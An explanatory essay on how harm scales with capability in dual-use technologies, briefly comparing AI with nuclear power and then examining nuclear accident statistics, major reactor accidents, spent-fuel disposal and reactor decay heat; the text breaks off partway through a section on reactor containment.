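# How risk grows with capability in dual-use technologies, from nuclear power to advanced AI

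## What does it mean to say that risk grows with capability?

Many technologies can do great good and great harm with the same abilities. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, powers both electricity plants and atomic bombs. The chemical process that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia helps produce both fertiliser and munitions. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that finds flaws in computer code can help both the people who repair the code and the people who attack it. As such a technology becomes more powerful, its dangers and benefits both change, though not necessarily at the same speed.

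Malcolm Murray writes in an essay on AI risk that AI, like nuclear power, has capabilities that bring great benefits and great risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of scholarship that looks to nuclear history for guidance on AI, finds the analogy prevalent in academic, policy and public discussion, though scholars dispute how far it holds. Murray's comparison describes how large the benefits and risks are, but leaves open whether risk rises in step with capability, faster, or hardly at all. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines capability and risk.

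### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

Capability means what a technology can do at a given level of development, such as how much power a reactor can produce or how difficult a task an AI model can complete. It differs from spread, which is how widely the technology is used. A country that builds a hundred copies of one reactor has more nuclear power, but none of the copies is more capable than the first. Increases in capability and spread both affect risk, and because they usually happen together, people can easily credit one with the effects of the other.

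Economists call the few inventions that reshape most of an economy general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea from the late 1980s, and *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) restates the three criteria. The technology must affect productivity across many industries, keep improving and getting cheaper, and lead to new products and processes in the industries that use it. Electricity is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Electric motors let owners power each machine separately and arrange them in the order of the work, which helped make the assembly line possible.

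Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey propose a stricter test in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They list six characteristics of a general purpose technology, including having no close substitutes, and accept that technologies can fit the category to different degrees. Some inventions have the potential but never realise it. Their example is the hydrogen fuel cell, which engineers have not made efficient enough for wide use.

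Nuclear power fits these tests poorly. Ruttan counts it among the general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century, but the history in his *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) gives reasons for doubt. American utilities did little nuclear research because they took a reactor to be "just another way to boil water". By the mid-1960s, experiments with rival designs had ended and two types of reactor had become the industry standard. Within about fifteen years, concerns over safety, health and the environment had stopped the expansion of capacity in the United States. Electricity, the main civil product of a reactor, passes the stricter test, but fission is only one way to generate it, alongside coal, gas and falling water.

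Nobody disputes that fission is dual-use. It is dual-use in the narrow sense of having both civilian and military uses, and in the wider sense that matters for risk, which is that the same knowledge, material or system can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Ruttan holds that one cannot understand the nuclear power industry apart from the military application of nuclear energy. The first American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, supports this view, since its pressurised-water reactor followed directly from the Navy's decision in 1950 to develop a reactor for submarines.

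AI has a stronger claim than nuclear technology to be general-purpose. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three criteria, though it supports this with a list of sectors, not a measurement of what AI has done in them. *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that much writing treats AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, when electricity and the computer are better models. This matters for risk because regulators have only a few sites and materials to watch when a technology has one main product, while a technology used throughout the economy has far more users and more ways to go wrong.

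### Hazard, exposure and risk

In ordinary speech "hazard" and "risk" are near synonyms, but risk analysts distinguish them, and doing so clears up much of the confusion about dangerous technologies. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of the field, defines a hazard as a source of danger, and risk as including the likelihood that the source will cause harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowing boat but a small one on a liner. The paper gives a rough equation in which risk equals hazard divided by safeguards. Nobody can put numbers into it as it stands, but it shows that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as people like, though never zero.

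The equation also separates hazard from risk. Hazard grows with capability almost by definition, since a machine that can do more can generally do more damage. The claim that risk grows with capability is empirical and may be false, because risk stays the same if engineers strengthen the safeguards as fast as the hazard grows.

Risk also depends on what is in the hazard's path. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, treats disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting people and places that are exposed and vulnerable. Exposure depends on location. A town ten kilometres from a reactor is much more exposed to a release of radioactive material than a town a thousand kilometres away. Vulnerability is how badly the exposed people or systems would be harmed. A town with a working evacuation plan is less vulnerable than a town at the same distance without one.

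*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this vocabulary to AI and treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because they are dual-use and may or may not lead to harm. In its biological example, the hazard is a model with advanced knowledge of biology, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same model may only ever be used for medical research. The paper also separates hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Greater capability might well increase hazards of competence and reduce hazards of incompetence, so a single verdict on whether "AI risk" has grown could be wrong about both.

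### Four measures of growth

Suppose that risk has changed. By which measure? At least four are in common use.

The worst case is the largest harm that a single failure or misuse could plausibly cause. The frequency is how often harmful events happen. Paté-Cornell notes that some people use "risk" for this alone, meaning the probability that a system fails in a given period. Total expected harm is the probability of each kind of event multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all kinds of events. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, points out that this total has a unit, such as euros per year or, for lives, deaths per year. Harm per unit of benefit is that total divided by what the technology produces, for example deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity.

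These measures can disagree. In an invented example, a country runs 100 power plants, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The expected harm is 100 × 1/10,000 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. The country later runs 200 plants, each twice the size, and its engineers have halved the accident rate per plant to 1 in 20,000. If the death toll is proportional to the size of the plant, an accident would now kill 2,000 people, and the expected harm is 200 × 1/20,000 × 2,000, or 20 deaths a year.

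| Measure | 100 plants | 200 larger plants |
|---|---|---|
| Output (one small plant = 1) | 100 | 400 |
| Worst case: deaths in one accident | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frequency: expected accidents per year, all plants | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total expected deaths per year | 10 | 20 |
| Expected deaths per year per unit of output | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Output has quadrupled. The worst case and the total expected harm have doubled, the frequency of accidents across the whole country has not changed, and the harm per unit of output has halved. An industry spokesman who says that nuclear power in this country has become twice as safe and a critic who says that it now kills twice as many people on average are both right. They agree on the facts, but the spokesman is measuring harm per unit of output and the critic is measuring total harm.

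Total harm is output multiplied by harm per unit of output, so it falls only when safety improves faster than output grows. Because output had grown fourfold, the engineers would have had to cut the accident rate to 1 in 40,000, a quarter of its old value, to hold the toll at 10 deaths a year.

Risk also depends on the period considered. Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth, the time horizon. In either version of the invented country, the chance of an accident is about 1 per cent in any one year and about one in three over forty years.

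### The frequency-consequence curve

Expected harm is a convenient measure of risk, but Kaplan and Garrick distrust it because it can hide how severe an event would be. For a single scenario, it is probability times consequence, which can be equal for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance, though the two are "clearly not the same thing at all", as they put it. Disaster planners also distinguish the two, calling the risk from frequent small events extensive and the risk from rare severe ones intensive.

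Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to define risk as the whole set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An analyst lists the scenarios in order of severity and adds up the probabilities from the most severe end, so that each scenario is listed with the chance of damage at least that severe. On a graph with damage on the horizontal axis and the chance of reaching or exceeding it on the vertical axis, the points form a descending staircase. A smooth line drawn through the steps is the risk curve, which later writers usually call the frequency-consequence curve. Analysts normally draw it on logarithmic scales, where each division marks a tenfold change. The curve approaches the probability of any damage at all at one end and the maximum possible damage at the other. The best-known early examples come from the Reactor Safety Study, an American government assessment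 of the 1970s, which showed the curve for reactors beside those for air crashes and dam failures.

The curve also shows when rare events dominate the average. An industry might have three kinds of accident. One kills 10 people and happens once in ten years on average, another kills 100 and happens once in a hundred years, and the third kills 10,000 and happens once in a thousand years. The first two each contribute 1 expected death a year and the third contributes 10, so five-sixths of the expected harm comes from an event that has roughly a 90 per cent chance of not happening in any given century. Someone with a hundred years of perfect records would most likely put the average at about 2 deaths a year, when it is actually 12.

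The steepness of the curve determines whether small or large accidents make up most of the expected harm. If accidents at least ten times as large are less than a tenth as likely, small accidents make up most of it, and a thorough record of past accidents is a fair guide to the total. If they are more than a tenth as likely, most of the expected harm comes from the largest accidents, and the average depends mainly on how large an accident can get. In that case, a technology's expected harm may rise a great deal when it becomes able to cause larger disasters, even if the accidents people ordinarily see don't change.

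Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence one would have of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a thousand numbered tickets. For events this rare there is little data, and in that case, they say, only probability can be used. That seems right, but it means the far end of a risk curve reflects the analyst's knowledge as much as the machine. They accept this, and hold that a full account of risk needs a family of curves to show how uncertain the analyst is about each part.

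### Three shapes of growth

In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to capability or use. Doubling the number of identical plants, if they are far apart and equally well run, doubles the expected deaths and leaves harm per unit of output the same. Total harm can also grow more slowly than output. It did in the example of the 200 plants, but only because someone improved the safeguards.

Harm can grow faster than proportionally when the damage from one failure grows faster than the size of the thing that fails. Suppose that in the invented country an accident at a plant twice the size would kill four times as many people, perhaps because the release reaches a second town. The expected toll becomes 40 deaths a year, and harm per unit of output returns to 0.1 because the deadlier accidents cancel out the engineers' reduction in the accident rate.

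Complexity can have a similar effect. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose Normal Accident Theory holds that in complex systems with little slack between the parts, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each component appears to work as intended. Ten components form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Most of those pairs never matter, but doubling the number of components more than quadruples the number of pairs a designer would have to check.

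The remaining shape is a sudden change at a threshold, where a new kind of failure becomes possible or a safeguard stops working. A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself only above a certain mass of fissile material. Similarly, if a river rises gradually, a three-metre flood wall keeps a town dry at one or two metres of water, but the town floods at three and a half.

Steady progress in capability can also produce something close to a threshold when a task has many steps that must all succeed. A person with a 50 per cent chance of success at each of ten independent steps completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step, they complete it about one time in ten, and at 95 per cent, about six times in ten. Anyone who counted only successful attempts would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise.

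This is the hardest of the three shapes to plan for. Accident records show proportional growth and, after some delay, faster-than-proportional growth. But a record gathered entirely below a threshold contains no failures of the new kind, however long and careful it is. Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't. People who approach a threshold without knowing where it is lack that safeguard.

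## What did nuclear power deliver, and what harm came with it?

The world's nuclear reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than in any earlier year. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's total as 2,850 terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is roughly what a European town of 150,000 people uses in a year. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports a lower total of 2,702 TWh in *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026), perhaps because it leaves out the electricity that plants use themselves. Reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, according to industry figures in Buckton's *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

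That share used to be larger. The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen put it at 15 per cent for the decade to 2009 in their 2013 study, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. Nuclear output has changed little since then, while the world's total electricity generation has grown a great deal. Their figures also imply that reactors generated about 66,000 TWh between 1971 and 2009. Another sixteen years at around 2,500 TWh a year bring the total to a little over 100,000 TWh.

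### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Every way of making electricity kills some people, whether through mining accidents, burst dams, falls from roofs or polluted air. Analysts compare the sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, which measures harm per unit of benefit. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* explains the rates by imagining a town that uses one terawatt-hour a year. If the town burned only coal, about 25 people would die early every year, mostly from air pollution, compared with one every 33 years if it ran only on nuclear power.

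| Source | Deaths per TWh, Our World in Data | Deaths per TWh, Kharecha and Hansen (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 28.7 (7.2 to 114) |
| Oil | 18 | not used |
| Gas | 3 | 2.8 (0.7 to 11.2) |
| Hydropower | 1 | not used |
| Wind | 0.04 | not used |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.074 (no range given) |
| Solar | 0.02 | not used |

The two columns agree on coal and gas, but this is weak confirmation because both take those rates from the same 2007 study of European power plants by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes its wind and solar rates from an accident database published by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues in 2016, and uses its own estimate for nuclear power. Death rates for coal also vary widely by plant and location, and Kharecha and Hansen use 77 deaths per TWh for China.

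The death rate for nuclear power depends on which deaths one counts. A rate of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour over 100,000 TWh comes to about 3,000 deaths, but some predictions of the eventual toll from the Chernobyl accident alone run to 60,000. Adding those would raise the rate to about 0.6. Nuclear power would then rank lower among low-carbon sources, with about fifteen times the death rate of wind, but it would still kill about a fifth as many people per terawatt-hour as gas and a fortieth as many as coal.

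Kharecha and Hansen used such death rates to estimate how many lives nuclear power had saved. They assumed that, without reactors, fossil fuels would have supplied the same electricity between 1971 and 2009. Coal plants would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65 per cent of its capacity, and gas plants would have replaced the rest, for a mix of about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. They multiplied the electricity by the death rates for these fuels and subtracted the 4,900 deaths they attributed to nuclear power. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths overall and 76,000 a year from 2000 to 2009, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000 for the annual figure.

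The result depends mostly on what would have replaced the reactors. If gas plants had replaced all of them, the same rates would give about 180,000 deaths averted, a tenth of the published figure. Kharecha and Hansen argue that coal was the more likely substitute because coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, running hours and cost. After Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper, Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never presumed nuclear power to be the only major alternative to fossil fuels and had given ranges as well as averages. Both points are fair, but neither shows what governments would have built. Their total also leaves out climate change and non-fatal illness, which would probably favour nuclear power, and any deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons, which would count against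 it.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment, the sealed building around the reactor, kept in nearly all of the dangerous material. The release was mostly xenon and krypton, gases that disperse quickly and do not build up in the body, with a very small amount of radioactive iodine. Researchers followed the health of local people for twenty years, and Kharecha and Hansen report that nobody has validly attributed a death to the radiation. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible,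 experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists the accident's cost as $11 billion.

The Chernobyl accident, in Soviet Ukraine, began on 26 April 1986 with a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power surged and the core exploded. The plant had no Western-style containment, and the burning core released radioactive material for about ten days, including some 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137 (a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second). The explosion killed two workers. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, whose count Kharecha and Hansen cite, attributes a further 43 deaths up to 2006 to the radiation. Of these, 28 were plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 were among the roughly 6,000 people who developed thyroid cancer. The Soviet authorities and their successors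 moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. Hakner puts the cost at $259 billion.

The larger death tolls for Chernobyl are predictions that nobody can check by counting, because a few thousand extra cancers can't be detected among the millions that would have occurred anyway. Most forecasters use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each unit of radiation adds the same risk, however small the dose. On a common estimate, a dose of 100 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by half a percentage point. Under the model, one millisievert raises it by a hundredth of that, so if a million people each received one millisievert, about 50 would die of it. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the worst-affected countries, used this method in 2005 to predict up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 people who had received the highest doses.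 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for Green members of the European Parliament, predicted 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

Much of the difference comes from how far from the plant the forecasters counted tiny doses. Kharecha and Hansen doubt that the model holds at such doses, and suspect that their own figure of 4,900 deaths for the whole industry may be a hundred times too high. They point out that researchers have found no evidence of large numbers of deaths. But this does little to show whether the model is right, because the extra deaths it predicts would be spread so thinly that they would be hard to detect.

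On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three cores melted, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings. The plant released roughly a tenth as much iodine and caesium as Chernobyl, and the wind carried much of it out to sea. No one died of radiation at the time, but the Japanese government later accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer resulted from his exposure. The evacuation killed far more people, especially elderly patients moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) reports at least 573 immediate deaths from the evacuation and cites a forecast of hundreds of cancer deaths to come. The prefecture's later count of deaths from the hardships of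 displacement passed 2,300, including people who had fled the tsunami. The accident cost $166 billion.

### The statistics of 216 events

Three accidents are too few to show a trend, so Wheatley and colleagues looked for one in the 216 nuclear accidents and incidents they could document from 1952 to 2014. The list covers uranium mills, fuel factories, reprocessing plants and waste stores as well as reactors. The researchers measured each event's severity in dollars, counting property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Most of their analysis uses the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, because small events often go unreported.

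The rate of these events dropped steeply after the 1960s and again after Chernobyl, and has stayed at about 0.003 per reactor per year since the late 1980s. Assuming 388 operating reactors, that is slightly more than one event a year worldwide.

The change in accident costs was less reassuring. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a working paper on an earlier version of the data, found that the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became much larger relative to the rest. The later costs follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The journal version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) put α between 0.5 and 0.6.

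At α = 0.55, an accident ten times as costly is 10^−0.55, or 0.28, times as likely. Large accidents begin to dominate the average on a frequency-consequence curve when this ratio is one-tenth, so here the few largest events account for most of the cost. The ten most expensive account for about 94 per cent, and Chernobyl and Fukushima alone for 84 per cent. A distribution with a tail this heavy has no finite average, so any estimate of the expected yearly loss depends on the maximum cost assumed for a single accident. In their working paper, Wheatley and colleagues estimated the loss at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and at $5.5 billion if one can cost up to ten times as much.

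Even this curve may understate the extremes. Didier Sornette, a co-author, uses the term "dragon king" for an event too large to belong to the same distribution as smaller ones, usually because some process amplified it once it had started. A reactor that loses its cooling and then its containment would be an example. In the working paper, the clearest signs of dragon kings are in the amount of radioactivity released. Four accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union) lie between 7 and 8 on a logarithmic scale, while all the others lie below 5. The test that separates them uses just 15 releases. It also counts all kinds of radioactivity alike, so Three Mile Island, which released harmless gases, is grouped with Chernobyl. The evidence in the same paper is weaker for costs, where chance alone would produce a pattern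 so marked about one time in ten. Wheatley and colleagues call the effect statistically significant in the enlarged data.

From the rate and the costs together, they estimate a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or a 0.5 to 1.2 per cent chance in any one year. For an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island, they estimate a 50 per cent chance every 10 to 20 years. These estimates assume that the fleet stays the same size and don't account for safety improvements since 2011. The working paper, which used fewer events, put the Fukushima figure at 50 years and warned of "tremendous" uncertainty.

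Cost is an awkward measure of severity. It captures ruined towns and abandoned farms, which a death count leaves out, but deaths hardly affect it. At $6 million each, the 43 radiation deaths at Chernobyl account for about a thousandth of that accident's cost. The third most expensive event on the list, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 sodium leak at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. It injured nobody and released no radioactivity to the surroundings, but it kept the reactor shut for years. By cost, it was worse than Three Mile Island. The cost estimates are also unstable. The 2015 working paper implies a little under $30 billion for Chernobyl, and a year later the same researchers put it at $259 billion, about nine times as much. Forecasts based on the most expensive accidents should therefore have wide margins of error.

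The results also depend on which events are counted. The Kyshtym tank belonged to a factory that made plutonium for Soviet bombs, so it is doubtful that it belongs in a history of civil nuclear power. After Three Mile Island the industry began to report more small events, which alone would have lowered the median cost, as the working paper acknowledges. The statistical model also assumes that accidents happen independently. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, found that this assumption fails when lesser accidents are counted along with major ones. When they let the rate vary over time, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core meltdown more than in the simpler models.

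The evidence suggests that past reforms reduced ordinary accidents but did not remove the possibility of extreme ones. Wheatley and colleagues go further and write that the reforms "apparently spawned" these extreme accidents, which they call dragon kings. That is hard to accept, because the American reforms after Three Mile Island could hardly have caused the explosion at Chernobyl, where the Soviet reactor's designers and operators had not adopted them.

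Later work at ETH Zurich, the Swiss university where Sornette is based, looked for evidence in precursors, which are events where some safeguards failed but others held, so that no accident followed. Precursors are much more common than accidents, and *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes 1,250 events chosen for their importance to safety. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) combines this kind of data with models of how reactors fail. It attributes 95 per cent of the risk to causes outside the reactor's own systems, as at Fukushima. Sornette and Ayoub calculate that if designers concentrated on those causes, the world's reactors would have an accident of Fukushima's scale about once in 300 years.

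That figure is closer to the older estimate than it looks. A 50 per cent chance in 60 to 150 years is the same as one accident every 87 to 216 years on average, so better designs would make such accidents between 1.4 and 3.5 times rarer. The newer study also finds a heavy tail and dragon kings. The main practical difference is that it gives engineers specific things to work on, such as a reactor's flood defences and backup power, which are easier to improve than a general tendency towards severe accidents.

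### Spent fuel

Unlike accidents, which are unpredictable, nuclear waste accumulates steadily as reactors generate electricity. The amount depends on how much heat each tonne of fuel produces. A modern light-water reactor, the most common type, gets about 45 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium and turns a third of that, 15 gigawatt-days, into electricity. Generating a gigawatt of electricity for a year (365 gigawatt-days) therefore takes about 24 tonnes of fuel. Older reactors got less heat from each tonne, and reactors that burn natural uranium discharge several times as much spent fuel for the same electricity.

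The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that the world's power reactors had discharged about 390,000 tonnes of spent fuel by the end of 2016, and that roughly a third had been reprocessed. Reactors have added thousands of tonnes every year since. This is a small amount for the electricity produced, since a coal plant with the same output as a reactor burns millions of tonnes of coal a year. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and some of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Nearly all the fuel that hasn't been reprocessed is stored in pools of water or in steel and concrete casks, often beside the reactors that used it.

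Finland has gone furthest towards disposing of spent fuel permanently. According to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*, the government on 22 October 2026 licensed Posiva to operate Onkalo, a repository in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. It is the first such facility to receive an operating licence. Spent fuel will first cool in pools for 20 to 50 years. Posiva will then seal it in iron canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick, lower them about 430 metres underground and pack them in bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and closes the gap between canister and rock. The licence allows 6,500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters.

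Disposal has not begun. UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository* reports that Posiva must first finish its tests and has not announced a starting date. *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), by Finland's nuclear safety regulator, STUK, found that the plant met the safety requirements for a licence, but STUK must approve the start separately. STUK's review ran years late. Its *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another, and had to show how the new clay would affect safety over at least tens of thousands of years. Finland has two nuclear power stations and has spent more than forty years preparing for disposal.

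The United States has many more reactors and no repository for their spent fuel. In 1982 Congress promised that the federal government would begin taking the fuel from utilities in 1998. In 1987 it told the Department of Energy to study a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's objections. The department applied for a construction licence in 2008, but the next administration tried to withdraw the application and Congress stopped funding the project. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel is now stored at more than seventy sites. The utilities sued over the broken promise, and taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion in damages.

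### Weinberg's bargain

In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", published in *Science* in 1972, Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. In the legend, Faust gives the devil his soul in exchange for extraordinary powers. The scientists offered cheap and almost inexhaustible energy, which Weinberg expected to come from breeder reactors that make more fuel than they use. In return, society would have to maintain institutions more watchful and longer-lived than any it was used to.

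Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making, although people often quote the phrase as an argument against nuclear power. He believed that society, not its nuclear experts, should make the choice. He compared the people who would have to look after reactors and waste to the "military priesthood" that already guarded nuclear weapons against accidental use. He also hoped that burying the waste deep in salt would leave later generations with little need to watch over it.

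The accidents support what he wrote about vigilance, because in each case somebody already knew of the weakness and the institutions did not act on it in time. A valve like the one that failed at Three Mile Island had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier. Soviet engineers had seen in 1983 that the control rods in reactors of Chernobyl's type could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site.

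The evidence on whether institutions can last long enough is mixed. The American government broke its promise after sixteen years. Finland's institutions have kept to one plan for four decades, but its repository will need them for much longer. Onkalo's licence runs to 2070, and Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, when the state will take over the sealed site. After that, the design relies on copper, clay and rock to contain the waste, much as Weinberg hoped. Engineers can shorten the time for which a society must look after its waste, but in Finland's case it is still about a century and a half.

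### The record by the four measures

As of 1979, the costliest accident at a nuclear power plant had cost $11 billion and caused no radiation deaths. The 1986 Chernobyl accident cost more than twenty times as much, killed dozens of people and may eventually kill thousands. The worst-case harm grew partly because larger reactors hold more radioactive material.

Safety improvements greatly reduced the rate of serious events per reactor, but the number of reactors grew, so serious events happened worldwide about as often as before. The 2015 working paper lists 44 events costing at least $20 million before 1980 and 59 from 1980 to 2014, or about one and a half a year in both periods.

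Total harm has risen in steps. Hakner estimates that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost $425 billion, five times as much as all other events combined, for a total of about $510 billion up to 2014. Estimates of the death toll range from a few thousand, mostly from the Fukushima evacuation and predicted cancers, to several tens of thousands.

These totals look much smaller when divided by the electricity generated. Reactors had produced nearly 80,000 TWh by 2014, so accidents had cost about two-thirds of a US cent per kilowatt-hour. That is a noticeable but not ruinous addition to the price of electricity, and the deaths remain far below those from the same amount of coal or gas power. But a single accident can change the average abruptly. The public death rate from reactor accidents was almost zero in 1985, before the Chernobyl accident raised it sharply in April 1986.

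Spent fuel has hardly affected any of these numbers so far, and its main cost to date has been money. But the stock grows with every terawatt-hour generated, and most of the period in which it could do harm is still to come.

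## Why did larger reactors bring a new kind of accident?

Larger reactors were more dangerous partly because they held more radioactive material, but also because they might fail in a new way. In the mid-1960s American experts realised that if a large reactor's core melted, the heat might break open the containment, which was supposed to stay intact whatever else went wrong. They had thought this could not happen in a small reactor.

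### Design by extrapolation

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to persuade utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

The reactors were also getting bigger, because manufacturers argued that a large plant would cost less per unit of power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that designs grew from 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000, while the industry had only operated reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers had used this "design by extrapolation" for coal plants since the early 1950s. It seemed to work at first, but by the late 1960s the results were disappointing, and one utility executive said his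 huge new coal units did not run like the old ones, as he had hoped they would.

The 515-megawatt Oyster Creek reactor began operating in 1969. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. It therefore approved those designs without being able to check them against Oyster Creek's operating record.

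The AEC's reviewers were also short of time. Between 1965 and 1970 their licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 per cent while their numbers rose by about 50 per cent, so each person had between four and five times as many cases. The cases were also harder, because the larger designs raised new questions. The average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

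### Decay heat

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds by inserting the control rods, but they can't stop all the heat. Fission leaves behind unstable atoms that go on decaying and giving off heat for years. A rough formula, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the amount:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the heat the reactor produced at full power, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose a reactor produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and has run for a year. An hour after shutdown t is 3,600, so the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, multiplied by 0.066, is about 0.011. The reactor is still giving off 1.1 per cent of its full power, or 32 megawatts. (Some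 versions of the formula use 0.062, which gives 30.)

| Time after shutdown | Decay heat, 3,000-megawatt reactor | Decay heat, 600-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 81 MW | 16 MW |
| One hour | 32 MW | 6 MW |
| One day | 14 MW | 3 MW |
| Thirty days | 4 MW | 0.8 MW |

The percentage is the same for both reactors, but the cooling system must remove the total heat, which is greater in the larger one. Thirty-two megawatts boils away about 50 tonnes of water an hour, compared with about 10 tonnes for the smaller reactor. If the water runs out, the fuel heats up until it melts.

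The containment must also withstand that heat, and its ability to do so depends partly on its volume. Manufacturers did not enlarge containments in proportion to their reactors. If a reactor's power rises fivefold and its containment's volume only doubles, each cubic metre must absorb two and a half times as much heat. Even if the volume also rises fivefold, the wall area rises only about threefold, so the building has less surface per megawatt through which to lose heat.

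### The containment stops being a guarantee

The AEC's 1962 rules on where utilities could build reactors assumed that much of the core might melt and that the containment would still hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. A history it published, *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025), describes the containment's role in the 1962 rules as a final, independent line of defence.

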